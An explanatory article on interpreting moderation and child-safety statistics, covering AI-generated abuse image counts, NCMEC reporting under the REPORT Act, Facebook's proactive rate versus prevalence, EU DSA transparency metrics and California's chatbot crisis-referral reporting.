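A much smaller count provides better evidence that AI-generated abuse images are becoming more common. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, judged 6,310 AI-generated images illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, and the analysts found about 2.8 times as many images per month in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. Since people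 assessed every image, false positives can't explain much of the increase. But analysts can count only what they find, so more staff or better searches would also raise the total.

### When a higher count is good news

A change in the law can raise a count even faster than a change in technology. The REPORT Act, which the US enacted in 2024, required online platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the law. NCMEC says the 2025 figure gives a more realistic picture of something companies previously had no duty to report, and doesn't interpret it as a twelvefold rise in trafficking.

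A fall in reports can also result from worse reporting. According to Capitol Releases (2025), a site that collects senators' announcements, a US senator wrote to Google, Microsoft, Discord and X in 2025 about a "puzzling and deeply troubling" sharp decline in their reports since the act passed. Deterrence or displacement could also have caused the decline.

This kind of scrutiny gives companies a reason to report too much. The law penalises failure to report, while the hotline and the police do most of the work of sorting out false or useless reports. According to Capitol Releases, NCMEC complained to the Senate that companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions lack basic information. In 2025, more than a tenth of the industry's reports contained too little information to show where the offence happened, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.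 Meta sent nearly 11 million reports that year, and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists consistency and quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of them.

Reports also contain many duplicates. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 48% were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Each copy may reveal another offender, so copies matter to the police, but they don't represent new abuse of another child.

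According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's for the same months. That ratio doesn't show whose users are more likely to seek or share abuse material without the number of users and uploads at each company and details of what each one scans.

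### Facebook's 97%

Facebook used to highlight its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that its own systems had found before any user reported it. For hate speech, the rate reached about 97% in 2021. That October, The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents in which employees estimated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views.

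The two figures can both be right because they have different denominators. Suppose people post 100,000 hateful posts, each with the same number of views. Facebook's systems find and remove 3,880, and users report another 120, which Facebook also removes. Its proactive rate is 3,880 out of 4,000, or 97%. But it has removed only 4% of the hateful posts, and the other 96,000 don't affect the proactive rate.

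Facebook's proactive rate can improve even as removals fall. If users report only 40 posts instead of 120, Facebook removes 80 fewer posts and the rate rises to 99%. This could happen if people moved their hateful posts to private groups where nobody objected to them.

The proactive rate counts a violation that the system missed only if a user reported it, so it leaves out violations that neither the system nor a user noticed. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook researchers, describes the rate more broadly, as comparing how much violating content the system finds with how much it misses.

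Facebook replied to the leak that it was wrong to focus on removals, and that a better measure was prevalence, the share of views that are of hate speech. It estimated that prevalence was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. It also said that it shows some posts to fewer people when it isn't certain enough to remove them.

Prevalence is a good measure of how often people see hate speech, but it doesn't refute the leaked estimate. Prevalence can be low even if a detector misses nearly everything, as long as few people post hate speech or the site shows it to few readers. If the leaked estimate was accurate for that period, removals can't have caused most of the fall in prevalence, because removing 4% of the views would lower it by only 4%. The rest must have come from showing posts to fewer people, changes in what people posted, or changes in measurement.

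Halevy and colleagues also acknowledge limits to prevalence. It weights all viewers equally, although some violations hurt certain people much more than others. It may rise after a successful crackdown, because well-meaning users stop breaking the rules while determined ones change their methods. Some severe violations, such as those involving child safety, are too rare to measure by sampling. For these, the researchers describe a substitute, the "action rate", which is the share of enforcement actions that began with an AI system. Like the proactive rate, it leaves out violations that nobody found.

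### What reporting laws require

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires companies to publish regular reports on their moderation. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that the law requires the wrong numbers. Most are what Davy calls operational metrics, such as counts of removals, notices and complaints. The law doesn't require companies to report recall, prevalence or precision (the share of flags that are correct). The only measures of quality it requires are "indicators of accuracy" for automated systems, and Davy considers the ones companies have published essentially meaningless.

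In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of this material, or Meta may have become better at finding it or started removing more harmless posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the increase probably came from mistakes. Davy couldn't tell how much, because people differ in how likely they are to appeal and Meta doesn't publish an estimate of its precision.

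Davy traces the EU's choice of metrics to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already reported voluntarily. The final list closely resembled their answers. Because the law specifies the metrics, regulators can't easily revise them. Davy is more hopeful about the parts of the act that require the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to give approved researchers access to data.

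Even simple counts under the act need careful reading. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing content and closing the account behind it count as two actions. Warnings appear in the category for suspensions, so a reader could mistake a warned user for a suspended one. For some broad categories, OpenAI calculates the typical time to act by taking the median of the smaller categories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contained. If a broad category contained two smaller ones, one with 10,000 notices and a median of one hour and the other with two notices and a median of 99 hours, its reported time would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI had handled at least half of the notices within about an hour.

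In 2019, outside experts asked Facebook to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate the figures. They would, because labelling them takes judgement, but Facebook already used such measures internally, and an independent reviewer could relabel part of the sample to see how much the figures depend on the company's judgement. A stronger concern is that a platform that chooses its own sample or labels could manipulate a published recall figure as easily as a count of removals.

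California has a similar requirement for companion chatbots. SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, starting in July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

A count of referrals differs from a count of bans because each referral may have helped someone. But a higher number isn't necessarily better. Suppose that two chatbots each have 1,000 conversations in which a user needs a referral. One refers 900 of these users and 100 others who don't need it. The other refers 400 of them and 600 others who don't. Both operators would report 1,000 referrals, although the second chatbot missed six times as many users who needed one. To distinguish them, the state would need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations,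 including those without a referral.

### The case for raw counts

Raw counts cost little to produce, because companies already record each ban, appeal and report. A good prevalence estimate takes thousands of human judgements, which a small company may not be able to afford.

Counts are also easier to audit than prevalence estimates. Because each report was a separate record, Amazon could review its 1,098,047 reports, retract the false ones and give NCMEC a corrected total. An outsider can't check a prevalence estimate without access to the sample and the private conversations in it. Publishing counts by company also exposed the problem, because Amazon's total was so far above everyone else's that researchers and journalists started asking what it meant.

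Counts show how much work enforcement creates, whether or not the flags are right. Appeals to Anthropic rose from about 280 a day in late 2025 to about 2,200 a day in early 2026, and a person or an automated system has to decide each one. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated more than 53,000 as urgent. Its staffing depends on the total as well as the number of urgent cases, because it has to sort through all the reports to find the urgent ones.

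Some totals matter in themselves. Each ban takes away someone's account, so the public has an interest in knowing that there were 11.4 million, even though the total is weak evidence about unsafe requests. A sample may contain none of the rarest and worst violations, so counts of confirmed cases may be the only numbers available. The 4,376 confirmed items in Amazon's data were a tiny fraction of what it scanned, but each was a record of abuse that someone could try to remove from the web.

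### What a reader needs beside a count

Most of the confusion about these figures came from missing context that the companies had or could have collected.

| Information beside the count | What it helps a reader rule out |
|---|---|
| What counts as one case, and how often the same person or item can be counted | One operator with thousands of accounts, or one image in many reports |
| Users, requests or views in the same period | Growth in use |
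| Totals for each rule and each method of detection | A new rule or a new tool |
| Dates of changes to thresholds, rules, coverage and products | A change in the company's own behaviour |
| The share of flags that people confirmed in a random sample | A rise in false flags |
| An estimate of missed violations from a random sample, with its margin of error | Displacement into forms that the detector misses |

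The last two rows require human review, but the others mostly require a company to describe what it has done. Pfefferkorn drafted a two-sentence explanation that Amazon could have given when it began sending its reports. Amazon would have said that the reports come from scanning training data for known images, that the threshold is low enough to produce many false positives, and that it knows of no AI-generated material in the reports.
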